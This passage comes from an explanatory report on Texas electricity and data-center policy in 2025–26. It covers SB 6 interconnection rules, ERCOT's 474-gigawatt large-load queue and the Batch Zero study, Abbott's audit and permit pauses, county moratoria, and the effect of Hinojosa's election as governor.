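- show control of the site through ownership, a lease or a similar right;
- disclose any similar request elsewhere in Texas that might lead it to change or withdraw this one;
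- make a financial commitment toward the transmission lines it needs, for example by posting security.

The disclosure rule covers only requests for power in Texas. A company that requests the same gigawatt in Abilene and in Ohio does not have to disclose the Ohio request, even though it may build only in Ohio.

SB 6 also gives ERCOT more control over large users in an emergency. Once nearly all market reserves are in use, ERCOT can order a data center with backup generators that cover at least half its demand to run them or cut its consumption. Utilities must also be able to cut off large users that connect after 2025 if a power shortage is severe enough to require forced outages. Abilene's first two buildings were running by then, so they appear to be exempt from that provision. ERCOT is also to pay large users that volunteer to reduce demand, with at least 24 hours' notice.

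If an existing power plant starts selling its output to a data center next door, the rest of the grid loses that supply even though no plant has closed. The plant's owner must therefore notify ERCOT, which has 120 days to study the effect. The PUC then has 60 days to approve the deal, reject it or attach conditions, and if it does nothing the deal goes ahead. The conditions must require any plant that can run on demand to offer the grid as much power in an emergency as it did before the deal.

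In July 2026 the PUC applied these rules to a second load at a site with a wind project. According to the trade publication Utility Dive, the commission concluded that letting the second load run while the first was curtailed would undermine the purpose of the law. A generators' association and the gas producer BKV warned that this approach could discourage similar projects. It might, but only at plants that existed before September 2025, because a developer who builds a new plant for its data center avoids the restriction. New plants also add supply, which the grid needs.

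#### Who pays for the wires

SB 6 also ordered a review of how users share the cost of transmission. Under the current method, a large user's share depends on its demand during the grid's peak in each of four summer months. A data center that draws 100 megawatts all year but cuts to 20 at those four peaks pays as if it were a 20-megawatt user, and everyone else pays the difference.

In a July draft rule on transmission rates, the PUC proposed using twelve monthly peaks instead. If the same data center avoided only the summer peaks, it would pay for an average of about 73 megawatts. It could still try to avoid all twelve, but it would have to predict each one, and shutting down AI chips is expensive. Masum (2026), in *Who Pays for the High-Powered Grid that Data Centers Need?*, reported in August that developers would pay for the lines to their own sites, but that it had not been decided whether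 they would pay directly for wider upgrades.

#### Which rules are final

| Subject | Status |
|---|---|
| Which large loads count in ERCOT's forecasts | In force since 1 March 2026 |
| Data centers beside existing power plants | Final, published in April 2026 |
| ERCOT's joint study of requests, Batch Zero | Approved 18 June 2026 |
| Fees, site control and security for new connections | Adopted 18 September 2026 |
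| Sharing of transmission costs | Proposed in July 2026, with a deadline of 31 December |

The Public Utility Commission of Texas' *16 TAC §25.205* is the rule on power plants. Separate rules from July require data centers to stay connected through brief voltage disturbances, because a sudden loss of hundreds of megawatts can destabilize a grid. A site that fails to do so must find and fix the cause, and ERCOT can disconnect it if the danger is imminent, according to Utility Dive.

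The PUC softened the interconnection standards considerably before it adopted them. Its March draft included a fee of $50,000 per megawatt, or $50 million for a 1-gigawatt campus, which would have become nonrefundable when the developer signed an interconnection agreement. A developer that withdrew, or fell more than six months behind, would also have forfeited 80 percent of the security left after the utility's costs, according to Mondaq's *Public Utility Commission of Texas issues proposed rules for large load interconnections*.

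The final version has no such fee and gives developers longer to meet their milestones (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*). A utility need not tell ERCOT about unused capacity until the customer is 24 months behind schedule. The utility then deducts any unpaid bills from the customer's security and returns the rest, according to Novaknown's *Texas Makes It Cheaper for Data Centers to Tie up the Grid* (2026). A speculator could therefore hold capacity for two years and get much of its security back. The rule keeps the $100,000 study fee that SB 6 required, but that fee is trivial compared with the cost of a campus like Abilene.

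### A queue of 474 gigawatts

Requests to connect large loads grew more than sevenfold in about 18 months. ERCOT's record peak demand is 85.5 gigawatts, set in August 2023.

| Date | Requests in the queue | Multiple of record peak | Share from data centers |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 63 GW | 0.7 | – |
| November 2025 | 226 GW | 2.6 | 77% |
| March 2026 | 410 GW | 4.8 | 87% |
| June 2026 | 474 GW | 5.5 | about 90% |

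The first two counts come from Latitude Media, an energy news outlet. The April count comes from Vegas (2026), in *ERCOT Update*, and the July count from Vegas (2026), in the later *ERCOT Update*. Both are presentations to state senators by Pablo Vegas, ERCOT's chief executive. Individual requests are also very large. When the queue had just passed 200 gigawatts, 80 projects had requests for more than 1 gigawatt each, according to Henry, in *Large Load Update*.

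Companies will not build everything in the queue. The Texas Tribune reported that a company had only to fill out an information form to join. Matthew Boms of the Texas Advanced Energy Business Alliance, a trade group, told the Tribune that speculators had joined without doing the work needed to finance and build anything. Industry experts suspect that serious companies also inflate the queue by filing several requests at once and waiting to see which succeeds. A company that wants one 1-gigawatt campus and applies in four places adds 4 gigawatts to the queue.

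The cost alone makes the total implausible. Abilene cost about $26 billion per gigawatt, including chips. At that price, the data centers in the queue would cost around $11 trillion, roughly a third of what the US economy produces in a year. They would also need power plants, and ERCOT added about 23 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024 and 2025 combined. Developers have asked to connect another 463 gigawatts, but 72 percent of that is solar and batteries, and developers won't build all of it either.

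Few of the requests are far along. ERCOT's breakdown from late July adds up to 498 gigawatts, slightly more than the June count. Of that total, 274 gigawatts had no study that qualified for Batch Zero, and only 65 gigawatts were eligible to keep capacity from earlier studies. Even less is being built. Industrial Info Resources counted $89.5 billion of data centers under construction in August 2026 in *Abilene's Stargate Project Campus Leads Texas' $89.5 Billion in Active Data Center*. At Abilene's cost per gigawatt, that is about 3.4 gigawatts. The capacity might be several times as large if the dollar figure leaves out chips, but it would still be a small part of the queue.

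The inflated queue distorts ERCOT's forecasts, which guide decisions about where to build transmission lines. In April 2026, ERCOT's preliminary forecast had peak demand reaching 368 gigawatts in 2032, with more than 250 coming from large loads. ERCOT says that number is wrong. The year before, utilities' figures had implied a peak of 218 gigawatts in 2031. ERCOT cut that to 145 in its adjusted forecast, partly because existing data centers had drawn only about half the power they requested, but even 145 would be 70 percent above the record peak. After 2026, ERCOT will count a large load only if the developer has signed an interconnection agreement that meets the new standards. That should make the forecasts more realistic, although the softer terms adopted in September make such an agreement cheaper to sign.

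The queue is exaggerated, but even the 65 gigawatts with the strongest claims are a concern. They equal three-quarters of the record peak demand, and Texas took decades to build a grid that could serve that peak.

### Why one-by-one studies failed

Until 2026, engineers studied each request separately. Suppose a transmission line has 500 megawatts to spare and a developer requests 400 for project A. Engineers find that A fits. Then another developer requests 300 on the same line for project B. Together the projects need 700, so engineers have to study A again because the first study didn't account for B. If a request for project C arrives before A is connected, the process starts again. Nobody could reserve capacity, so a developer with land and money could be delayed for years by nearby projects that were never built.

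This was tolerable when the queue held 40 to 50 projects, but ERCOT received 225 new requests in 2025. Batch Zero is its first attempt to study many requests together. ERCOT's board adopted the plan in early June 2026, and the PUC approved it on 18 June. The same day, federal regulators told most other grid operators that their rules for large loads were inadequate and needed replacing.

ERCOT (2026) sorts the projects into three groups:

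- **Base load** has already passed certain studies and keeps the capacity it got from them.
- **Studied load** has done part of the work. It may get everything it asked for, part of it, or nothing until a later batch.
- **Excluded load** must wait for a later batch.

In the example, A might be base load and keep its 400 megawatts. B, as studied load, could get the remaining 100 in 2028 and the other 200 once the line is upgraded. ERCOT would reserve both allocations, so C could no longer affect them. The study is to give each project a yearly allocation for 2028 through 2032, along with its costs and a joint plan for new lines.

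ERCOT's schedule before the governor's pause on data centers in August was to begin the study by 2 September 2026 and give developers their allocations in spring 2027. Developers would then have until about June to post security and prove that they control their sites. A final transmission plan would follow in the fall.

Developers have good reason to want a place in the first batch, which gets whatever capacity the grid has now. Later batches may have to wait years for new lines, Webb (2026) reported in *Texas approves plan to review first batch of data centers*. A data center can shorten the wait by building its own generation, which reduces the capacity it needs from the grid. It can also connect before all the upgrades are finished if it lets ERCOT turn down its consumption whenever nearby lines are overloaded.

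Arushi Sharma Frank, an energy consultant, told Utility Dive that Batch Zero was the first design for large loads that "actually solves" reliability, affordability and siting together, but her claim was premature because ERCOT had not yet studied any projects under it. Batch Zero reserves capacity, which should end the repeated restudies, but it is less clear whether it can separate real projects from speculative ones. About 205 gigawatts qualified in the preliminary count, 2.4 times ERCOT's record peak demand. ERCOT planned to check a sample of developers' claims against purchase orders and land agreements, but the most demanding test comes in 2027, when developers have to commit money.

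A company can also avoid the queue by building a site with no grid connection, which generally falls outside ERCOT's process, although it may have to register with the PUC. On-site gas generators cost more than grid power, but they may be worth it for a developer in a hurry. In the week that the PUC approved Batch Zero, Microsoft announced a 2-gigawatt data center in Pecos, in West Texas, and said it would pay for all the energy infrastructure.

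## The pause on data centers and the change of government, June to December 2026

Political pressure to slow data centers came first from rural counties. Texas cities can zone land, but counties have almost no authority over what landowners build outside city limits.

### Hood and Hill counties

Hood County, southwest of Fort Worth, has six planned data centers, according to New Project Media's *Texas lawmakers exploring data center legislation options amidst rising opposition*. The largest, from the developer Sailfish, would have a capacity of 3 gigawatts, two and a half times the planned size of Stargate Abilene. In February 2026, residents asked the county commissioners for a moratorium. State Sen. Paul Bettencourt, a Houston Republican, warned the commissioners that they had no legal power to impose one, and he and a House colleague urged Paxton to investigate any county that tried. The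 commissioners rejected the moratorium 3 to 2, according to Texas Scorecard's *Hood County Rejects Citizen Pleas for Moratorium on Data Centers*.

Cheryl Shadden, a nurse practitioner, lives across from a data center in Granbury, the county seat. At a July event, she described "noise 24/7" that she said had gone on for three years, which means it began before Stargate. She also said data centers were taking 2.5 million gallons of water a day from the Brazos River and Lake Granbury. Gina Hinojosa's campaign reported the event in *Hinojosa Calls on Greg Abbott to Put Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026).

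That figure is high. Texas data centers used about 25 billion gallons in 2025, or roughly 200,000 gallons a day for each of the approximately 335 in operation. Shadden's number is 12 times that, so it may cover several sites or include a gas plant's cooling water. The statewide total is only about two gallons a day per Texan, but the water comes from particular rivers and aquifers. The local groundwater district was worried enough to pause permits for more than 50 million gallons, an amount data centers would use in 20 days at the rate Shadden gave.

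Hill County, to the southeast, went further and in May passed a one-year moratorium for its unincorporated areas, where developers were considering eight data centers, according to Lee (2026), in *Texas county passes 1-year data center construction ban*. A developer sued for $100 million, and the county rescinded the measure a month later. MultiState reports that the suit led other counties to abandon similar plans. In June, San Marcos became the first Texas city to pass a moratorium. El Paso requires a 300-foot buffer between data centers and homes.

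More than 30 of the state's 254 counties have passed resolutions asking the Legislature for more authority, according to August testimony by Public Citizen. Without that authority, a county often has to offer a developer a tax break to get limits on things like noise or distance from homes. The county may therefore give up some of the tax revenue that made the project attractive in exchange for protections that a city could simply require.

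### Do the projects pay their way?

The best argument for a data center is the property tax revenue. If local governments taxed $1 billion of buildings and chips at a combined 2 percent, they would collect $20 million in the first year, from a business that adds no students to local schools. The revenue would fall as the chips lost value, and a tax abatement could remove much of it. Companies have also put $340 million into rural community projects to improve their reputations, according to The Texas Tribune's *Data Centers in Texas*.

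The argument from jobs is much weaker. To qualify for the state's sales tax exemption as a large data center, a company has to invest $500 million but create only 40 jobs. Public Citizen puts the cost of the exemption at $1.1 billion in 2025 and says more than 160 data centers use it. If each employed only the 40 people required, the state would be giving up about $170,000 a year per job. Actual employment may be higher, and construction employs many more people, but mostly for only a few years.

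The tax exemption cost $14.6 million in 2014–15 and will cost an estimated $3.3 billion in 2028–29, according to Axios' *Gov. Greg Abbott calls for broad data center rules* (2026). These figures overstate the loss if companies would have built elsewhere without the exemption. That was plausible in 2013, when legislators created it to attract an industry, but is less so now that developers want several times more power than the grid can supply.

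In a University of Texas poll of 1,200 registered Texas voters in August, 57 percent opposed a data center in their community and 30 percent supported one.

### Abbott's three orders

In November 2025 Abbott praised Texas as the "epicenter of AI development". On 10 June 2026 he wrote to Thomas Gleeson, the chairman of the PUC, telling the commission to use its existing powers to keep data centers from raising household electricity bills. Developers were to pay the full cost of the infrastructure that serves them. He left the broader changes to the 2027 Legislature (Warner, Thornton and Belcher, 2026, *Texas Gov. Greg Abbott Calls for Sweeping Legislative Action on Data Centers*). At a campaign stop on 30 June he said the state should end the industry's tax break and ban AI data centers from rural neighborhoods. Gleeson replied on 17 July, listing what the agencies had already done and asking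 that legislators give them more authority.

The second order, on 3 August, halted approvals. Abbott told the PUC and ERCOT to audit every data center advancing through the interconnection process before letting any more go ahead. The Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026) lists what each project has to disclose:

- tax breaks, grants and other public money, whether received or expected;
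- yearly and peak electricity use, and any plans for on-site generation;
- yearly and peak water use, the source of the water and the type of cooling;
- measures to protect neighbors, such as noise controls, setbacks and traffic improvements;
- who owns and controls the project.

The agencies' requirements are mostly questions. Abbott said that projects failing to meet them "must be denied connection", but his order set no maximum for noise, water use or subsidies. A developer could therefore pass by accurately describing a project that uses a lot of water and receives large subsidies. The state did need the information, though. By June, only 28 of the 377 companies that the PUC had asked about their water and power use had responded, according to The Texas Tribune's *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them* (2026).

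On the same day, ERCOT postponed Batch Zero, its first joint study of large-load requests. ERCOT had already planned to check some developers' claims, and the order added new questions and a new timetable. On 14 August ERCOT officials told the PUC that the audit would cover 250 to 300 projects, with combined requests for about 200 gigawatts, according to ABC13 Houston's *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data centers* (2026). A month later the number had grown to more than 400 data centers, according to Weber's *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers* (2026). ERCOT published its community impact questions on 18 September, more than six weeks after the order.

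ERCOT aimed to finish the audit in December, and officials warned that the pause could affect its long-term demand forecast (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December*). If Batch Zero starts after the audit and takes as long as planned, developers would get their allocations in the summer or fall of 2027 instead of the spring. Demand on the grid reached a record 91.3 gigawatts on 12 August, up from the 2023 peak of 85.5.

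#### How the industry responded

Developers mostly cooperated. The Data Center Coalition, a trade group for large technology companies, said an audit could "showcase the good actors" if regulators did it quickly. Skybox and Mara were among the companies that promised to meet Abbott's standards, and power companies endorsed ERCOT's plan to study projects in batches, according to *More Data Center Operators Commit to Abbott's Texas Standards* (Patel, 2026). Vantage and SB Energy, which are developing the Stargate campuses in Shackelford and Milam counties, also promised to meet the standards.

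Public Citizen thought Vantage's promise meant little. It told legislators that the company had obtained permits for some backup generators at a San Antonio site without public notice and applied for the rest after construction began. When Vantage doubled the number of generators, it halved the hours it assumed they would run, which kept the estimated pollution below the threshold for a stricter permit.

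The research firm BloombergNEF estimated that the audit could delay 49.8 gigawatts of projects and cost them up to $15 billion (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). That is at most about $300 million per gigawatt, or a little over 1 percent of what a gigawatt cost at Abilene. A company competing to train AI models can bear that cost more easily than a year's delay.

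The pause also complicated decisions about power lines. Three days before the order, Lt. Gov. Dan Patrick and state Sen. Charles Schwertner, both Republicans, had asked the PUC to reject $33 billion in extra-high-voltage lines, according to E&E News' *Texas data center approval halt scrambles grid plans*. Those lines could serve oil and gas fields as well as data centers, so the PUC cannot judge the need for them from the data center queue alone.

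#### Environmental permits

On 21 September Abbott ordered the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ) to stop issuing permits to data centers until ERCOT and the state's water planning board completed their audits. The TCEQ issues air pollution permits and the stormwater permits that construction sites need. Abbott explained that the agency would have to consider the findings in future decisions (Cobler 2026, *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers*).

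Public Citizen soon accused the TCEQ of continuing to issue permits. The agency denied this, then shut down an online filing system that watchdog groups had complained about.

### What the pause missed

The August order did not affect data centers that were already operating, according to Linklaters' *Texas hits pause on new data center grid connections*. It also did not cover sites below 75 megawatts, sites outside ERCOT's territory, such as Meta's in El Paso, or sites that generate all their own power. Public Citizen argued that the pause might encourage developers to build gas plants, since a company with its own plant does not have to wait for ERCOT. The September order partly fixed this serious flaw, because gas generators need air permits, but developers that already had their permits could proceed.

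The grid pause and the permit halt seem to have barely affected Abilene. Its first buildings were running long before August, and crews were still working there on 26 August. It had obtained its early air permits through a fast process meant for minor polluters, according to Floodlight's *This permit, common for dry cleaners, is now being used to build*. The Shackelford campus will run on its own gas generators, so the grid pause did not affect it, and the permit halt would have affected it only if it still needed permits. The Milam County project and Microsoft's expansion at Abilene were at greater risk of delay if they still needed approval for a grid connection, though neither developer announced one.

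Agriculture Commissioner Sid Miller, a Republican, called the August order "all hat and no cattle" and wanted a special session to pass laws. Hinojosa, then a Democratic state representative from Austin and Abbott's opponent for governor, said that a pause with no minimum length "could be for one day".

### The November election

On 3 November Hinojosa defeated Abbott, who had led in the August poll. James Talarico, a Democrat, beat Paxton for the US Senate, and Democrats won every statewide office, including attorney general. They will also control the Texas House from January, while Republicans keep the state Senate (Cobler 2026, *Bill filing begins for a divided 2027 Texas Legislature*).

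Hinojosa had promised an immediate moratorium on new data center permits until the Legislature passed protections. *Texas data centers face uncertain future after Hinojosa wins governor's race* (Kearney and Crooks, 2026) reports that she made this a central message in the final weeks of the campaign. Abbott also ran on restricting the industry but had a harder time being believed. He had signed a 20-year tax exemption for large data centers in 2015, and the Texas Tribune found that he took $9 million from donors with ties to the industry while calling for regulation.

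*Democrats' Victory in Texas Raises Potential for Environmental Reform* (Martin and Baddour, 2026) attributes the Democratic win partly to anger over data centers. That is plausible, but it's hard to say how many votes the issue changed. *Texas hits brakes on data centers — and Elon Musk's plans* (Bickerton, 2026) cites an analysis that found members of Congress who supported data centers were more likely to lose, but Democrats did well across the country, so party could explain much of that pattern. Voters restricted data centers in most of the 41 local measures on ballots in ten states, which is better evidence because those votes were only about data centers.

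#### Abbott lifts the permit halt

Hinojosa had predicted that Abbott would end the pause on 4 November, the day after the election. According to *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win* (Mesa, 2026), Abbott ended it on 13 November, when his office told the TCEQ that ERCOT had finished gathering information about effects on communities, and the agency was issuing permits again by 16 November.

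Abbott's September order had required completed audits, a stricter condition than a finished survey. ERCOT had still not published its audit on 7 December, when The Dallas Focal's *ERCOT to Release Audit on AI Data Centers' Impact* (2026) said it would appear that week. It is unclear whether the separate pause on grid approvals has ended. Developers have about two months to obtain environmental permits before Hinojosa takes office on 19 January 2027, a week after the legislative session opens.

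### What Hinojosa can do without the Legislature

| Measure | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Pausing grid approvals or environmental permits | An order to the agencies, as Abbott gave |
| Replacing regulators | A vacancy and the Senate's consent |
| Ending the sales tax exemption | A statute |
| Giving counties power over noise, water and setbacks | A statute |
| Banning nondisclosure agreements with data center companies | A statute |
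| Requiring union labor | A statute |
| Voiding water contracts that threaten a town's supply | A statute |

Hinojosa could restart the pause with a letter, but the agencies might resist. Abbott appointed the commissioners of the PUC and the TCEQ to fixed terms, and the Republican Senate has to confirm any replacements she picks. A developer could also sue over an open-ended halt, as one did in Hill County, although a state agency has a much stronger claim to control its own permits than a county has to control land use.

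A moratorium that lasts until new laws pass would also give her some leverage over the Senate. If senators blocked her bills, the moratorium would have no obvious end date, and companies that want permits would have a reason to lobby for a compromise.

Legislators began filing bills for the 2027 session on 9 November, and limits on data centers were among the first (Fechter and Cobler, 2026, *Data center limits, minimum wage hike and Medicaid expansion open bill filing*). Repeal of the tax exemption probably has the best chance of the major proposals, since both Abbott and Hinojosa called for it. County powers will be harder to pass because Bettencourt firmly opposed Hood County's moratorium. Union labor rules seem unlikely to pass a Republican Senate.

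The election's effect on rules for AI systems is harder to predict. Hinojosa's priorities for the session all concern data centers. The next attorney general, who has promised more consumer protection, can immediately use TRAIGA's investigative powers and the older consumer laws. Replacing TRAIGA's intent standard would require a new statute, and every state senator, Democrats included, voted for the bill that contained that standard. In Washington, Talarico will have a vote if Congress again tries to freeze state AI laws, and will serve alongside Ted Cruz, who led the last attempt.
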